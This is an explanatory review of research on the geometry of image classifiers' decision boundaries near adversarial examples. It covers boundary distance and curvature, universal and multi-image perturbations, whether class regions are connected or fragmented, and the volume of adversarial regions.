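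The boundary probably either curves around the image in many directions or has many separate pieces nearby. If it were flat, every direction perpendicular to the shortest path to it would run parallel to it. A linear classifier with ten classes has nine flat surfaces around its predicted class, so an exact search finds at most nine perpendicular directions that reach the boundary, whereas the ordinary ResNet-50 has 50. An imprecise search and the limits on pixel values could raise the linear count, but it is hard to see how nine flat surfaces could stay this close in 50 perpendicular directions. Running the same search on a linear classifier would be a useful control.

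The distances to the boundary don't depend much on the network's size. An ordinary WideResNet-70-16 had nearly the same distances as the much smaller ordinary ResNet-50. The random seed also made little difference on MNIST, where distances varied less between five seeds for the same image than between images for the same seed. The five boundaries could still lie in different places, because these results cover only distance.

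The slow growth also has a limit on MNIST. A change of length 2 along the first direction fools the ordinary MNIST network on 98% of the images, but only 51% along the third direction and 5% along the tenth. For the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the comparable drop, at length 0.25, is from 98 images to 89. For more than 95% of the MNIST images, the search found fewer than 30 directions. The two sets of results differ a great deal in this respect, although Paiton and colleagues call them largely consistent. The difference may arise partly because most MNIST pixels are already close to black or white and can move only toward the opposite extreme.

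### Whether adversarial examples are isolated

Paiton and colleagues found that most of the combinations of directions they could measure met the boundary at similar distances. They say their measurements contradict both Szegedy and colleagues' suggestion that adversarial examples are isolated and Yu and colleagues' 2019 suggestion that sharp protrusions of the boundary cause them. If a misclassified region were small and isolated, or a thin spike, the boundary would be close in one direction but much farther away in neighbouring ones.

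For the CIFAR-10 networks, this is good evidence that misclassified regions are not usually isolated points or needle-like spikes. It is less informative about the cracks that Shu and colleagues describe. The search along each line finds one place where the label changes but doesn't check how soon the correct label returns, so the misclassified region could be wide but very thin. The search could also miss a narrow misclassified stretch closer to the image.

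The distances are upper bounds because the optimiser may miss a shorter change, so the boundary may be even closer than reported. This uncertainty matters more for the finding that the distances grow smoothly, because the order in which a greedy search picks directions affects how they increase. The 50 directions are also fewer than 2% of the 3,072 available, and the search selected them because the boundary is close along them. A subspace of that size can occupy a negligible share of the space around the image.

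Along many random combinations, the boundary lay outside the cube of valid pixel values, so Paiton and colleagues left these measurements out. In some subspaces they could use only about 40% of the directions for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 60% for the adversarially trained one. On MNIST, the ordinary network's boundary was outside the cube in 90% of the directions, even in six dimensions. Larger changes to an image are more likely to leave the cube, so the remaining distances probably make the boundary look closer than it is on average.

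### The measured curvature

Paiton and colleagues tested curvature on 50 images, in up to ten directions for each. Their networks used a smooth function called ELU instead of ReLU. (They call ELU twice differentiable, which is true of its standard form except at zero.) The substitution had little effect on accuracy, but the curvature results may not carry over exactly to ReLU networks.

Every boundary point tested had both positive and negative principal curvatures. The curvature was much stronger along the directions the search found than in random subspaces. This fits the success of the $\sqrt{d/m}$ rule, since a boundary can bend sharply in a few directions and still look flat in nearly all random slices. The boundary was also more curved between an image and its adversarial examples than between two test images.

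Near clean inputs, the ordinary network's mean curvature tended to be negative, which by the formula means that the misclassified region bulges towards the image. This partly reflects the choice of points, because the points on an uneven surface nearest to an observer tend to be on bulges. Where the surface curves around the observer, a point can be the nearest only if the radius of curvature there is at least as large as the point's distance from the observer. The negative sign is therefore weak evidence about the boundary as a whole. It also means that the measurements rule out only sharp protrusions, not broad ones.

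Paiton and colleagues tested their method on spheres, where every principal curvature has the same known size. It recovered that size almost exactly, though their comparison ignored the sign of the curvature. They report that two earlier formulas, by Poole and colleagues (2016) and by Moosavi-Dezfooli (2019), fail this test.

The criticism of Poole and colleagues' formula seems mistaken. The formula produces $n$ values in $n$ dimensions, but the sphere's surface has only $n-1$ curvatures. The extra value is a zero for the direction at right angles to the surface. On a sphere of radius $r$, this zero would produce an average error of $1/(nr)$ even if all the other values were correct, and every error in the published comparison equals $1/(nr)$. Without the zero, the formula gives the right curvatures. Moosavi-Dezfooli's printed formula does have a mistake, because it omits a division by the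 squared length of the gradient. The published test can't show whether the code behind his results had the same mistake.

### One change that fools most images

An adversarial change normally fools the network on one image, but a universal perturbation is a single small change that alters the label of most images. *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) attributes universal perturbations to shared directions in which the boundary curves around many different images.

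The first model assumes flat boundaries. If the shortest changes that alter each image's label lie close to one subspace of $m$ dimensions, then adding or subtracting some direction in that subspace changes the label of most images, at a length proportional to $\sqrt{m}$. For a linear classifier with ten classes, $m$ is only nine. For the deep networks studied, $m$ is typically larger than the number of classes, so the flat model allows perturbations much longer than those that work in practice.

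Shared positive curvature is a better explanation. In the earlier example, the boundary had a radius of curvature of 2, and a sideways step of 0.97 reached it. If the boundary curves at least that tightly around many images along the same direction, a slightly longer step in that direction crosses it for all of them. The step needed in this example grows roughly as the square root of the radius. The theorem of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues covers an $m$-dimensional subspace of such directions. It guarantees a universal perturbation of length roughly $\sqrt{R} + R/\sqrt{m}$, where $R$ is the radius and all lengths are in units of the distance to the boundary. The second term dominates once $R$ is larger than $m$, so the guarantee is useful only if the boundary curves tightly enough. The theorem also predicts that random vectors from the subspace work as universal perturbations.

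To test the prediction, they trained a LeNet on CIFAR-10 and found the boundary point nearest to each of 100 training images. They averaged the second-derivative matrices at these points and kept the directions with the largest average positive curvature. Random vectors from the subspace spanned by these directions fooled the network on nearly 85% of new images. The vectors were a fifth as long as the random noise needed to fool it on most images. By the $\sqrt{d}$ rule, their length was still roughly ten times the distance to the boundary. An earlier algorithm achieved a similar rate but needed at least 2,000 training images.

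These curved directions are rare. Slices in random directions looked nearly flat, and most principal curvatures were close to zero. A few positive curvatures can matter even when the average over thousands of directions is negative, so the result is compatible with the negative mean curvature that Paiton and colleagues measured. The curved subspace of one network also partly overlapped with that of a network of another design, which may help explain why universal perturbations transfer. Training a network on some of these perturbations protects it little, because the subspace contains many others that point in very different directions.

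### What adversarial training changes

Adversarial training moves the boundary away from clean inputs. Paiton and colleagues write in their abstract that distances "reduce", but they measured an increase. The distance also increases along directions other than the one where the boundary is closest. In the table above, a change of length 0.5 along the fifth direction fools the ordinary network on every image and the adversarially trained one on only four. The adversarially trained network's distances also vary less between the chosen directions.

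The boundary also becomes less curved, and it flattens more near clean inputs than between test images. Part of this flattening could come from scale, because enlarging a surface sevenfold without changing its shape divides every curvature by seven. A fairer comparison would multiply each curvature by the boundary distance, as Fawzi and colleagues do in their condition. Paiton and colleagues compare the raw values, so their results don't establish how much of the flattening is a change of shape.

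Adversarial training also affects which classes lie nearby. For each class of image, Paiton and colleagues recorded the wrong labels found along the 50 directions and computed their entropy, which is higher when the labels are more evenly mixed. In the ResNet-50, entropy rose for eight of the ten classes (from 1.41 to 1.98 for deer, for example) and fell for birds and ships. In the WideResNet, it rose for only six classes, and it fell for cats, for which it had risen in the ResNet-50. With only ten images per class, this is weak evidence for a general rule. Paiton and colleagues interpret the more even mix as a weaker link between how close classes lie and how similar they are in meaning. However, they also note that the changes that fool the adversarially trained network look more meaningful, such as wheel-like shapes on boats that it labels as cars.

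These adversarially trained networks are no longer the strongest. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks networks by their accuracy under attack. In its main CIFAR-10 table, attacks can change each colour value by up to eight levels out of 255 (an L-infinity limit of 8/255). A WideResNet-94-16 published by Bartoldson and colleagues in 2024 held first place in April 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first in June. It classified 93.68% of clean images correctly and 73.71% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.

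*MeanSparse* (2024) adds a step to trained networks that suppresses small variations in their internal features. Applied to the network by Bartoldson and colleagues, it reached a higher score, 75.28% under AutoAttack. An attack adapted to the added step reduced the score to 73.10%, so RobustBench ranks the model second. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) still calls it the most robust model because his comparison uses only the AutoAttack score.

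Bunzel's comparison covers 98 networks from this table, none published after 2024. Their accuracy averages 53.44% under attack, and their clean accuracy averages 7.6 percentage points below that of ordinarily trained networks of the same or a similar design. For L2 changes of length 0.5, the average accuracy under attack is 76.36% across 20 networks. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 of Paiton and colleagues kept 65.4% at that length, so its boundary may be closer to the data than is now typical for such networks. Even for the leading network under the L-infinity limit, the boundary is within eight grey levels of about one in five of the clean images it classifies correctly.

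## Whether a class forms one region or many pieces

Suppose a small change to a photograph of a cat makes a network label it "ship". The altered photograph might lie in a small, isolated "ship" region surrounded by "cat", or at the end of a long extension of the region that contains real photographs of ships. We can't tell these cases apart from the boundary's distance and curvature near the photograph, because both measurements may be the same in either case.

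### Three meanings of "fragmented"

The decision region for label $c$ is connected if, for any two of its points $x_1$ and $x_2$, a continuous curve $\gamma(t)$ with $\gamma(0) = x_1$ and $\gamma(1) = x_2$ joins them without leaving the region. Otherwise the region is disconnected, and "fragmented" may simply mean disconnected.

"Fractured" may also describe how a region looks in a slice. If a horizontal plane cuts through both arms of a U-shaped tube, it shows two separate discs, even though the tube connects them through the bend. A tube that snakes up and down through the plane leaves a whole row of separate pieces. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) warn of this effect in *Understanding Nonlinear Implicit Bias via Region Counts in Input Space*. Points that are connected within the slice, however, must also be connected in the full space, because any path in the slice is also a path in the full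 space.

Finally, "fragmented" may mean that an image has many differently labelled cells near it. This can be true even if every class is connected. For example, when two combs interlock, a short line across the teeth passes from one comb to the other many times, yet each comb is a single piece.

### Pockets or broad regions

Szegedy and colleagues wanted to explain how a network could classify test images well when each image had an adversarial example close to it. They suggested, without testing the idea, that adversarial examples have "extremely low probability" and so almost never appear in a test set. In their proposal, these examples are also dense, like the rational numbers, so virtually every test image has one nearby.

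In *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin describe a classifier that has to separate positive numbers from negative ones. It is right about every irrational number and wrong about every rational one. A number drawn at random from an interval is irrational with probability 1, so the classifier practically never errs, but every number has misclassified numbers arbitrarily close to it. Tanay and Griffin ask why a neural network would learn such a strange rule. The only explanation Szegedy and colleagues had suggested was that deep networks are highly nonlinear.

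A network's scores change continuously with the input, so the analogy can't be literally right. If "cat" has the highest score at some image, it also has the highest score everywhere in a small ball around that image, so errors aren't dense there. Similarly, a misclassified point with no tie for the top score is surrounded by other misclassified points, so every pocket has some volume. The looser claim that many small, separate pockets are scattered around the data could still be true.

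Goodfellow and colleagues proposed broad, contiguous regions instead. This follows from their linear account of adversarial examples. Once a change has crossed a flat boundary, any longer change in the same direction also ends up on the wrong side. Later work mostly took this view, according to a summary in *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018), and the distances that Paiton and colleagues measured in 50 directions fit it better than isolated points do. (They say that adversarial examples occupy "dense regions", meaning solid ones, whereas the "dense" set of Szegedy and colleagues is scattered like dust.)

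A contiguous region can still be isolated from the rest of its class. A region classified as "ship" could be wide in fifty directions and still not connect to any real image of a ship. Ruling this out requires following the region away from the starting image.

### Paths between images with the same label

Fawzi and colleagues did this in 2017 with CaffeNet, an early network for ImageNet photographs. Their algorithm starts with two images that the network labels, say, "puma", and takes the midpoint of the straight line between them, which is an equal blend of the two. If the blend has another label, the algorithm adds the smallest change it can find that restores the "puma" label. It then samples points along the two segments that join the midpoint to the original images. If any sampled point has the wrong label, it repeats the procedure on each segment, and it stops when all the sampled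 points are labeled "puma".

They tested 1,000 pairs of images in each of three settings. In the first, both images were photographs from the validation set with the same predicted label. In the second, one of the two was instead a photograph of something else, altered by an attack until it got that label. In the third, it was random noise altered in the same way. The algorithm found a path for all 3,000 pairs, and the paths were nearly straight.

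The pairs with an attacked photograph are the best evidence against pockets. If a photograph of a dog that the network calls a puma lay in a sealed pocket, no path within the puma class would join it to a photograph of a puma. The search found a path for all 1,000 pairs, so the share of attacked photographs in sealed pockets is probably below 0.3% for this network and attack. However, an attack may seldom land in the smallest pockets, and a path could cross a narrow gap between two sampled points undetected. The same search could test whether paths connect the boxes of Shu and colleagues, which has not yet been tested.

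The regions are not convex. A convex region would contain every blend of its points, but on ImageNet, random blends of two images from the same region kept their label about 80% of the time, and blends of five or more usually lost it.

Fawzi and colleagues also found that, for a LeNet and another small network trained on CIFAR-10, the boundary is nearly flat in most directions and strongly curved in a few that different images share, as in the work on universal perturbations. They collected 200 of these shared directions and measured how much of a given change to an image lies in the subspace they span. For the LeNet, projecting a random change onto the subspace keeps a quarter of its length, about what would be expected by chance ($\sqrt{200/3072} \approx 0.26$). The projection keeps 64% of the length for adversarial changes but only 10% for the difference between two photographs. A straight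 path between photographs therefore mostly avoids the directions to which the network is most sensitive, which helps explain why so many blends of two images keep their label.

### Whether the regions have holes

A connected region can have a hole, as a ring does. A path within the ring joins any two of its points, but a loop around the hole can't shrink to a point without leaving the ring. A connected region is called simply connected if every loop in it can shrink to a point without leaving the region.

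Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, looked for holes in the decision regions of six ImageNet networks, including two vision transformers. They joined four images with the same predicted label into a loop, using the path search of Fawzi and colleagues for each side, and tried to stretch a surface of four-cornered patches across it. If a sampled point on a patch has the wrong label, the algorithm divides the patch into four and moves any new interior corner with a wrong label back into the region. It accepts a patch without further checks once all four corners have the right label and lie within half a grey level of each other, averaged over the pixels.

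The algorithm filled all 6,000 loops, 1,000 per network, but Swaminathan and Akgün had to complete 61 of them after the first run, using other images of the same class for some of these. They also tested the method on an artificial region with a known hole. It correctly failed to fill loops around holes with a radius of half a grey level or more, but it missed holes with a radius of a quarter of a grey level or less.

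That resolution is coarse compared with the distance to the boundary. For an image of CIFAR's size, changing every value by half a grey level gives an L2 distance of about 0.11, and the boundary of Paiton and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network was typically a little over 0.1 from the image. For the larger ImageNet inputs, the same limit is about 0.76. When Swaminathan and Akgün sampled two finished surfaces more finely, 6 of 8,450 points had the wrong label, all in patches that the algorithm had accepted because they were small. The experiment is good evidence against large holes but can't exclude thin cracks. The surfaces may also pass through points with pixel values outside the valid range, so it might not be possible to fill the same loops using only valid images.

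Training appears to make the regions simpler. The algorithm filled all 2,000 loops for small networks trained on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, but only 877 of 1,520 for untrained networks of the same design. The rest remained unresolved at the algorithm's finest subdivision. However, the untrained networks gave nearly every image the same label, so Swaminathan and Akgün had to adjust those networks' scores to get a variety of regions, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training.

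### When a network must have connected regions

Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein (2018), in *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions*, prove that some networks can't have disconnected regions. Their theorem requires that no hidden layer has more units than the layer before it, and that the first has no more than the input:

$$d \geq n_1 \geq n_2 \geq \dots \geq n_{L-1},$$

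where $n_k$ is the number of units in layer $k$ and layer $L$ is the output. The activation function, which transforms each unit's value, must be continuous, strictly increasing and able to take every real value. Leaky ReLU satisfies this, because it shrinks negative values instead of replacing them with zero. Each hidden layer's weight matrix must also have full rank, so that it loses no more dimensions than the reduction in width requires. Matrices that come out of ordinary training almost always do.

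The proof works backwards from the output. In the last hidden layer, the points labelled "cat" satisfy one linear inequality for each rival class, so they form a convex set, which is connected. Reversing the activation function deforms this set continuously, so it stays connected. Reversing the linear step replaces each point with a point, line or higher-dimensional flat set of possible inputs, and the result is again connected. Repeating both steps for each layer shows that the "cat" region is connected in the space of images.

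If a narrow layer comes before a wider one, the theorem no longer holds. Nguyen and colleagues construct a network with two inputs, a hidden layer of one unit and then one of two units, which assigns the first label exactly where

$$x_1 + x_2 > 2 \quad \text{or} \quad x_1 + x_2 < -4.$$

The points (3, 0) and (−5, 0) both get this label, but every path between them crosses the strip where the network gives the other label. The boundary is two parallel straight lines, so a region can be in two pieces even when its boundary is flat.

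The theorem would also fail with a higher limit on width. Nguyen and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer to separate two classes of points in the plane. With two hidden units the regions were connected, as the theorem requires, but with three they could be disconnected.

The theorem doesn't cover most image networks. They tend to use ReLU, for which Nguyen and colleagues give a counterexample, and their early layers are often wider than the input. For example, 64 filters that each produce a 32 by 32 map turn the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image into 65,536. These networks can form disconnected regions, so the theorem doesn't explain why Fawzi and colleagues found a path for every pair.

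Nguyen and colleagues also argue that connected regions can cause adversarial examples. They rotated a single handwritten 1 to make two classes, one with rotations of up to 5 degrees either way and the other with rotations of 15 to 20 degrees either way. The second class should form two pieces, since the upright digits lie between its left-leaning and right-leaning members. A network with 784 leaky-ReLU units in its hidden layer classified all the training images correctly, but the theorem implies that its region for the leaning class is connected. They found a path from a left-leaning digit to a right-leaning one through a slightly altered upright digit. They sampled 10,000 points on each half of the path, and the network assigned them to the leaning class with high confidence.

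In this example, the adversarial region is a bridge connecting the parts of a class, so a connected region is not a sign of robustness. Nguyen and colleagues recommend at least one layer wider than the input, which may remove the need for such bridges, but small changes to the input still fool ordinary ResNets, which already have such layers.

### Islands in a plane through three images

Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, count the pieces in two-dimensional slices of input space. Each slice is the plane through three randomly chosen training images, and they record the network's label at 2,500 points around the triangle that the images form. The fragmentation score is the number of connected patches in a plane, averaged over 1,000 planes. The reproducibility score is the share of points where two networks give the same label, averaged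 over 500 planes.

They trained ResNet-18 networks of different widths on CIFAR-10. The width $k$ is the number of filters in the first layers, and its standard value is 64. In one series, 20% of the training labels were wrong. As the width grew, test error fell until $k = 4$, rose to a peak at $k = 10$ and then fell again, a pattern known as double descent. The peak is close to the interpolation threshold, the width at which a network can just fit its training data. The fragmentation score also peaked sharply there, and reproducibility dropped, so networks with different seeds divided the plane differently. With correct labels, the score had a much smaller peak at about $k = 7$.

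Somepalli and colleagues conclude that most of the islands at the peak are unnecessary oscillations of an unstable boundary, rather than patches needed to fit the wrong labels. Each mislabelled image does need a patch of its wrong label around it, but wider networks fit nearly all the mislabelled images with fewer patches in total. They also measured the distance from each image to the edge of its region in random directions, and beyond $k = 10$ this distance grew even for the mislabelled images.

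In *Is network fragmentation a useful complexity measure?*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2024) found the same peak with a smaller convolutional network and 10% wrong labels. The peak also appeared when they drew the planes between the network's internal features instead of between images, although the number of patches fell from layer to layer. The cause is unknown, but it doesn't seem to be large weights.

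Networks of standard width have few islands in such planes. Li and colleagues counted the regions on straight lines between two random training images and found an average of 3.26 for fully trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. For networks that fit their training images, this average can't be below 1.9, because nine in ten pairs have different labels, and a line between images with different labels crosses at least two regions. A typical line therefore crosses only one or two more regions than the minimum. Across training settings, networks with more regions had a larger gap between training and test error (correlation 0.98).

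Networks of standard width are still easy to fool, so islands in these planes can't be what makes them vulnerable. Planes through photographs also run mostly along the differences between photographs, and Fawzi and colleagues found that these directions contain little of the sensitive subspace.

The islands at $k = 10$ may connect outside the plane, as the discs of the bent tube do. The path search of Fawzi and colleagues could test this, but Somepalli and colleagues prefer counting in planes because it takes less computation.

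The reproducibility scores also vary by type of network. When trained by ordinary stochastic gradient descent, two standard ResNet-18 networks with different seeds agree on about 84% of the points, and two vision transformers on about 75%. These points are mostly blends of images, so the scores don't directly measure how often the networks would label photographs differently.

Planes through three images with shuffled pixels look quite different, with large uniform regions. Somepalli and colleagues offer a proof that this is inevitable. If a score between 0 and 1 changes by at most $L/\sqrt{d}$ per unit of distance, then for an image of random pixels it lies within $t$ of its median with a probability of at least

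$$1 - \frac{L\,e^{-2\pi d t^2/L^2}}{\pi t \sqrt{d}}.$$

The bound is useful only if $L$ is small. In the ordinary network of Paiton and colleagues, the boundary was often only 0.1 from a clean input. If the score for the correct class is near 1 at the input, it must fall to a half or less over that distance, which makes $L$ at least about 270. The bound is then negative for every $t$ up to 1, so it guarantees nothing and doesn't explain the uniform regions that the pictures show.

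### One change that gives a hundred images chosen labels

The largest estimate of the number of cells around an image comes from *Multi-attacks* (Fort, 2023). A multi-attack is a single change that, when added to many images, makes the network give each one the label the attacker chose for it. The same change might switch one image's label from cat to tree and another's from tortoise to plane. Fort used gradients to adjust the change until the network's outputs matched the targets. For a ResNet-50 with 1,000 classes and 224×224-pixel inputs, this worked for every image in batches of up to about 160.

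Fort estimates the number of cells with a toy model. Each image has $N$ cells within reach, and a shared change moves every image into one of its own cells. The labels of these cells are random and independent between images. With $C$ classes, a change gives all $n$ images their chosen labels with probability $(1/C)^n$. For one of $N$ changes to succeed, $N(1/C)^n$ must be at least about 1, which gives

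$$N \approx C^n = \exp(n \log C).$$

If an attacker can change 100 images at once and there are ten classes, $N$ is $\exp(230.3)$, or $10^{100}$. With 1,000 classes it is $10^{300}$.

However, the formula counts combinations of labels across images, and these can be numerous even if each image has very few cells. Suppose a classifier labels a two-pixel image "A" if both pixels are above 0.2 and "B" otherwise. The images (0.3, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.3) are both labeled "A". Lowering the first pixel of both images by 0.15 changes only the first image's label, lowering the second pixel by the same amount changes only the second image's, and lowering both pixels changes both labels. An attacker can produce all four combinations, so the formula gives $N = 4$, although each image has only two regions within reach.

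The gap is far larger when the same classifier has 100 pixels. Suppose there are 100 images, each with a different pixel at 0.3 and the others at 0.9. An attacker can produce any of the $2^{100}$ combinations of labels by lowering the right pixels, so the formula gives about $10^{30}$ cells around each image, but there are still only two regions, and both are connected. The toy model leaves out the possibility that the same change moves one image across a boundary but not another.

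The number of pixel values, $d$, might explain much of Fort's result without any cells. An image gets its chosen label when that label's score exceeds the other $C - 1$ scores. If the scores respond linearly to the change and all the responses are independent, one change can give $n$ images their chosen labels as long as $n(C-1) \leq d$. For Fort's ResNet-50 this allows 150 images, close to the 160 he reports. The match may be a coincidence, since the number of images he could attack seemed to grow with the logarithm of the resolution, while $d$ grows with the square of the resolution.

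The cells also may not be close to the image. Fort notes that the changes are large compared with the usual L-infinity limit of 8/255. Random noise was as easy to attack as photographs, so the result isn't specific to the surroundings of clean inputs. Training does have an effect, because networks trained on random labels allowed attacks on more images at once.

Fort also used the method to design slices. By optimising two changes together, he found a plane through a photograph of a biplane in which the labels spell "AGI" and form a picture of a tortoise. He also found a direction from a photograph of a bird along which the label stays "nematode" up to 160 times the original change, although he had optimised it only up to 60 times. These searches show that both elaborate patterns and long uniform stretches exist, but not how common either is around an image.

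## The dimension and volume of adversarial regions

Shu and colleagues conjecture that the uncertainty regions and transferable adversarial regions have zero volume, meaning that a random image has zero probability of falling in one.

### Two conjectures and a theorem

The conjecture is meant to explain why networks trained on over a million ImageNet photographs still have adversarial examples. As Shu and colleagues read the theory, a network's error on new images should shrink towards zero in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the number of training images, $n$, grows. Adversarial examples could still exist if the misclassified regions had zero probability. Shu and colleagues also conjecture that the network's function is discontinuous at the edges of these regions and perhaps inside some of them.

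Theorem 1 supports the zero-probability conjecture. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be a collection of regions in the cube $[0,1]^d$, each with fewer than $d$ dimensions. The collection may be infinite, as long as one could number its members 1, 2, 3 and so on. Suppose that two networks $M_1$ and $M_2$, trained on the same data, give the same label everywhere outside $\mathcal{L}$ but disagree somewhere inside it. Then their expected errors on a new image are equal:

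$$E[\text{loss}(M_1)] = E[\text{loss}(M_2)].$$

A region with fewer than $d$ dimensions has zero $d$-dimensional volume, just as a line has zero area. A countable union of such regions also has zero volume, because their volumes sum to zero. If the images follow a continuous distribution, a random image therefore lands in $\mathcal{L}$ with probability zero. Everywhere outside $\mathcal{L}$, the two networks make the same mistakes.

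A classifier of two-pixel images could be wrong at every point on the vertical lines $x_1 = 1/2$, $1/3$, $1/4$ and so on, and right everywhere else. Its expected error would be zero, the same as a perfect classifier's.

The theorem holds if "continuous" means that the distribution has a density, so that sets with zero volume have zero probability. It's not enough for each image to have probability zero. Suppose images have two pixels, and real images are spread evenly along the diagonal of the square, where the two pixels are equal. The diagonal has no area but contains all the real images, so two classifiers that differ only there can have errors of 0% and 100%. Real photographs may also lie on a surface with zero volume. CIFAR-10 files certainly form a set with zero volume, because each value has 256 levels and so only finitely many files are possible. A network could therefore mislabel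 every possible file without affecting its error under a distribution with a density.

Adversarial regions don't need to have zero volume for a classifier to have low test error and still fail near almost every image. Test error is an average over images from the data, whereas an attacker picks the worst point near each image. Goodfellow and colleagues' linear classifier for 3s and 7s had a low test error but misclassified almost all the altered digits. The region it assigns to each digit is everything on one side of a flat surface, so both regions have volume.

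### Why a misclassified point has room around it

Because a standard network's scores are continuous, a misclassified point without a tie has other misclassified points all around it. How far they are sure to extend depends on how fast the scores can change, which has a limit within the cube of possible images. Let $K$ be a number such that the difference between any two class scores changes by at most $K$ per unit of L2 distance (a Lipschitz constant). Suppose that at some point a wrong class leads every other class by at least $m$. A step of length $t$ reduces that lead by at most $Kt$, so the wrong class still wins as long as

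$$t < \frac{m}{K}.$$

The network therefore mislabels every point in a $d$-dimensional ball of radius $m/K$ around the point. In the two-pixel example, the linear classifier's score at (0.64, 0.71) is $1.92 - 2.84 + 0.6 = -0.32$, and it changes by at most 5 per unit of distance, so the classifier mislabels everything within $0.32/5 = 0.064$ of that point.

The guaranteed ball can be small for a neural network. For Paiton and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network, $K$ is at least about 10 if a lead of nearly 1 in probability disappears within 0.1 of an image. With $K = 10$, a wrong class that leads by 0.5 at a point is guaranteed to lead throughout a ball of radius 0.05 around it. With $K = 1{,}000$, the radius is 0.0005, which is still not zero.

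Although the boxes of Shu and colleagues have few dimensions, a full-dimensional ball of misclassified images surrounds every misclassified sample in them, unless two classes tie exactly for the highest score. Similarly, if one network classifies an image as a 1 and another classifies it as a 2, neither with a tie, each keeps its label throughout some ball around the image, so they disagree throughout the smaller ball. For networks with continuous scores, the assumptions of Theorem 1 can therefore hold only if every disagreement occurs at a point where at least one network has a tie. The theorem is correct, but it doesn't describe the disagreements in the boxes.

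Whether the discontinuity conjecture is true depends on whether the network's function returns a label or scores. Shu and colleagues assume that it returns only a label. A label has to jump, say from "cat" to "ship", wherever it changes, so the conjecture is trivially true at every decision boundary, including a linear classifier's. The conjecture is false for the scores, which change continuously through a tie. The scores also satisfy the Lipschitz condition that Shu and colleagues say matters for proofs about generalisation, although the constant may be very large.

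A weaker form of the zero-probability conjecture could still be true. If no camera produces these altered pictures, the regions have zero probability under the distribution of photographs, however thick they are. This is close to what Szegedy and colleagues suggested in 2013. But Shu and colleagues base their conjecture on the low dimension of the boxes, and that dimension is low only because the procedure holds the other pixels fixed.

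### Regions that sampling can't find

Shu and colleagues note that random sampling near an image finds no adversarial examples, so the misclassified part of its neighbourhood may seem negligible. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) quantifies this part using a measure from Webb and colleagues (2018), the probability that some wrong class scores at least as high as the correct one after a random change to the image.

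For a flat boundary we can calculate this probability. Let the boundary be at distance $r$, and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every value. Only the part of the noise that points along the shortest path matters, and it also has standard deviation $\sigma$. The probability of crossing is therefore

$$\Phi(-r/\sigma),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The noise as a whole has a typical length of $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. The table gives the result for a boundary at distance 0.25 in the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, ignoring the limits on pixel values.

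| Typical length of the noise | Standard deviation per value, in grey levels | Probability of crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 6 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| 2 | 9.2 | 2 × 10⁻¹² |
| 5 | 23 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 46 | 8% |
| 20 | 92 | 24% |

At length 1, the noise is four times as long as the shortest adversarial change, but the boundary is 13.9 standard deviations away. A computer that had tested a billion noisy copies per second since the Big Bang would almost certainly not have found a single error, even though the misclassified region fills half of the space. Sampling with weak noise therefore can't distinguish a region with no volume from a very large one.

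Small shares of volume are also misleading in high dimensions, because a region can fill a tiny fraction of a neighbourhood's volume and still be nearly as wide as the neighbourhood. The volume of a ball in 3,072 dimensions is proportional to the 3,072nd power of its radius, so a ball with 97% of another's radius has only about 2 × 10⁻⁴¹ of the larger ball's volume.

This weakens an argument for using noise as a defence. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (2026) argues that adversarial regions are rare around an input, so unpredictable noise will probably move an attacked image out of them. If the boundary is flat, however, noise of length 1 is as unlikely to bring back an attacked image that lies 0.25 beyond it as it was to push the clean image across. Noise helps if the attack stops just past the boundary, because it then brings back about half of the images. The rarity of adversarial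 regions around the clean image doesn't determine how far past the boundary an attack stops.

The decision boundary has no volume, so Burfitt and colleagues measure the layer of points within a distance $\varepsilon$ of it. They draw random points from a chosen part of the space and run an attack from each one to search for a nearby change of label. Apart from sampling error, the share of points where the attack succeeds within $\varepsilon$ is a lower bound on the layer's share of the volume, because an attack can miss a boundary.

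### Noise around adversarial images

Adding noise to an adversarial image can also test the region on the other side of the boundary. Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, did this for a linear classifier and a convolutional network on MNIST, and for OverFeat, an early ImageNet network with 146,523 input values. For each model, they made 125 adversarial images and added noise to both the adversarial image and its original, 100 times at each noise level. The variance of the noise ranged from 1/32 to 32 times that of the adversarial change.

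The adversarial images were not isolated. Completely removing the wrong label took noise considerably stronger than the perturbation that had caused it, especially for OverFeat. The original images were much more stable than the adversarial ones, and Tabacof and Valle conclude that adversarial regions are less well behaved than the regions around correctly classified images.

A flat boundary would produce much of the same pattern. An attack that minimises its change stops just past the boundary, while the original image lies the full length of that change away on the other side, so the original should be far more stable under noise even if the two regions are equally large. Noise of a given length is also less likely to undo the attack in higher dimensions. If the attack overshoots the boundary by 1% of its length, noise of the same length as the attack returns about 39% of the images to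 their original class in MNIST's 784 dimensions, but fewer than one in 10,000 in OverFeat's 146,523. The greater persistence of OverFeat's adversarial images is therefore weak evidence that their regions are larger.

The results for the linear classifier agree with this account. Weak noise restored the correct label more often than it did for the convolutional network, but strong noise left a larger share of images with the adversarial label. When a single flat boundary separates two classes, noise of any strength can restore the correct label for at most half of the images.

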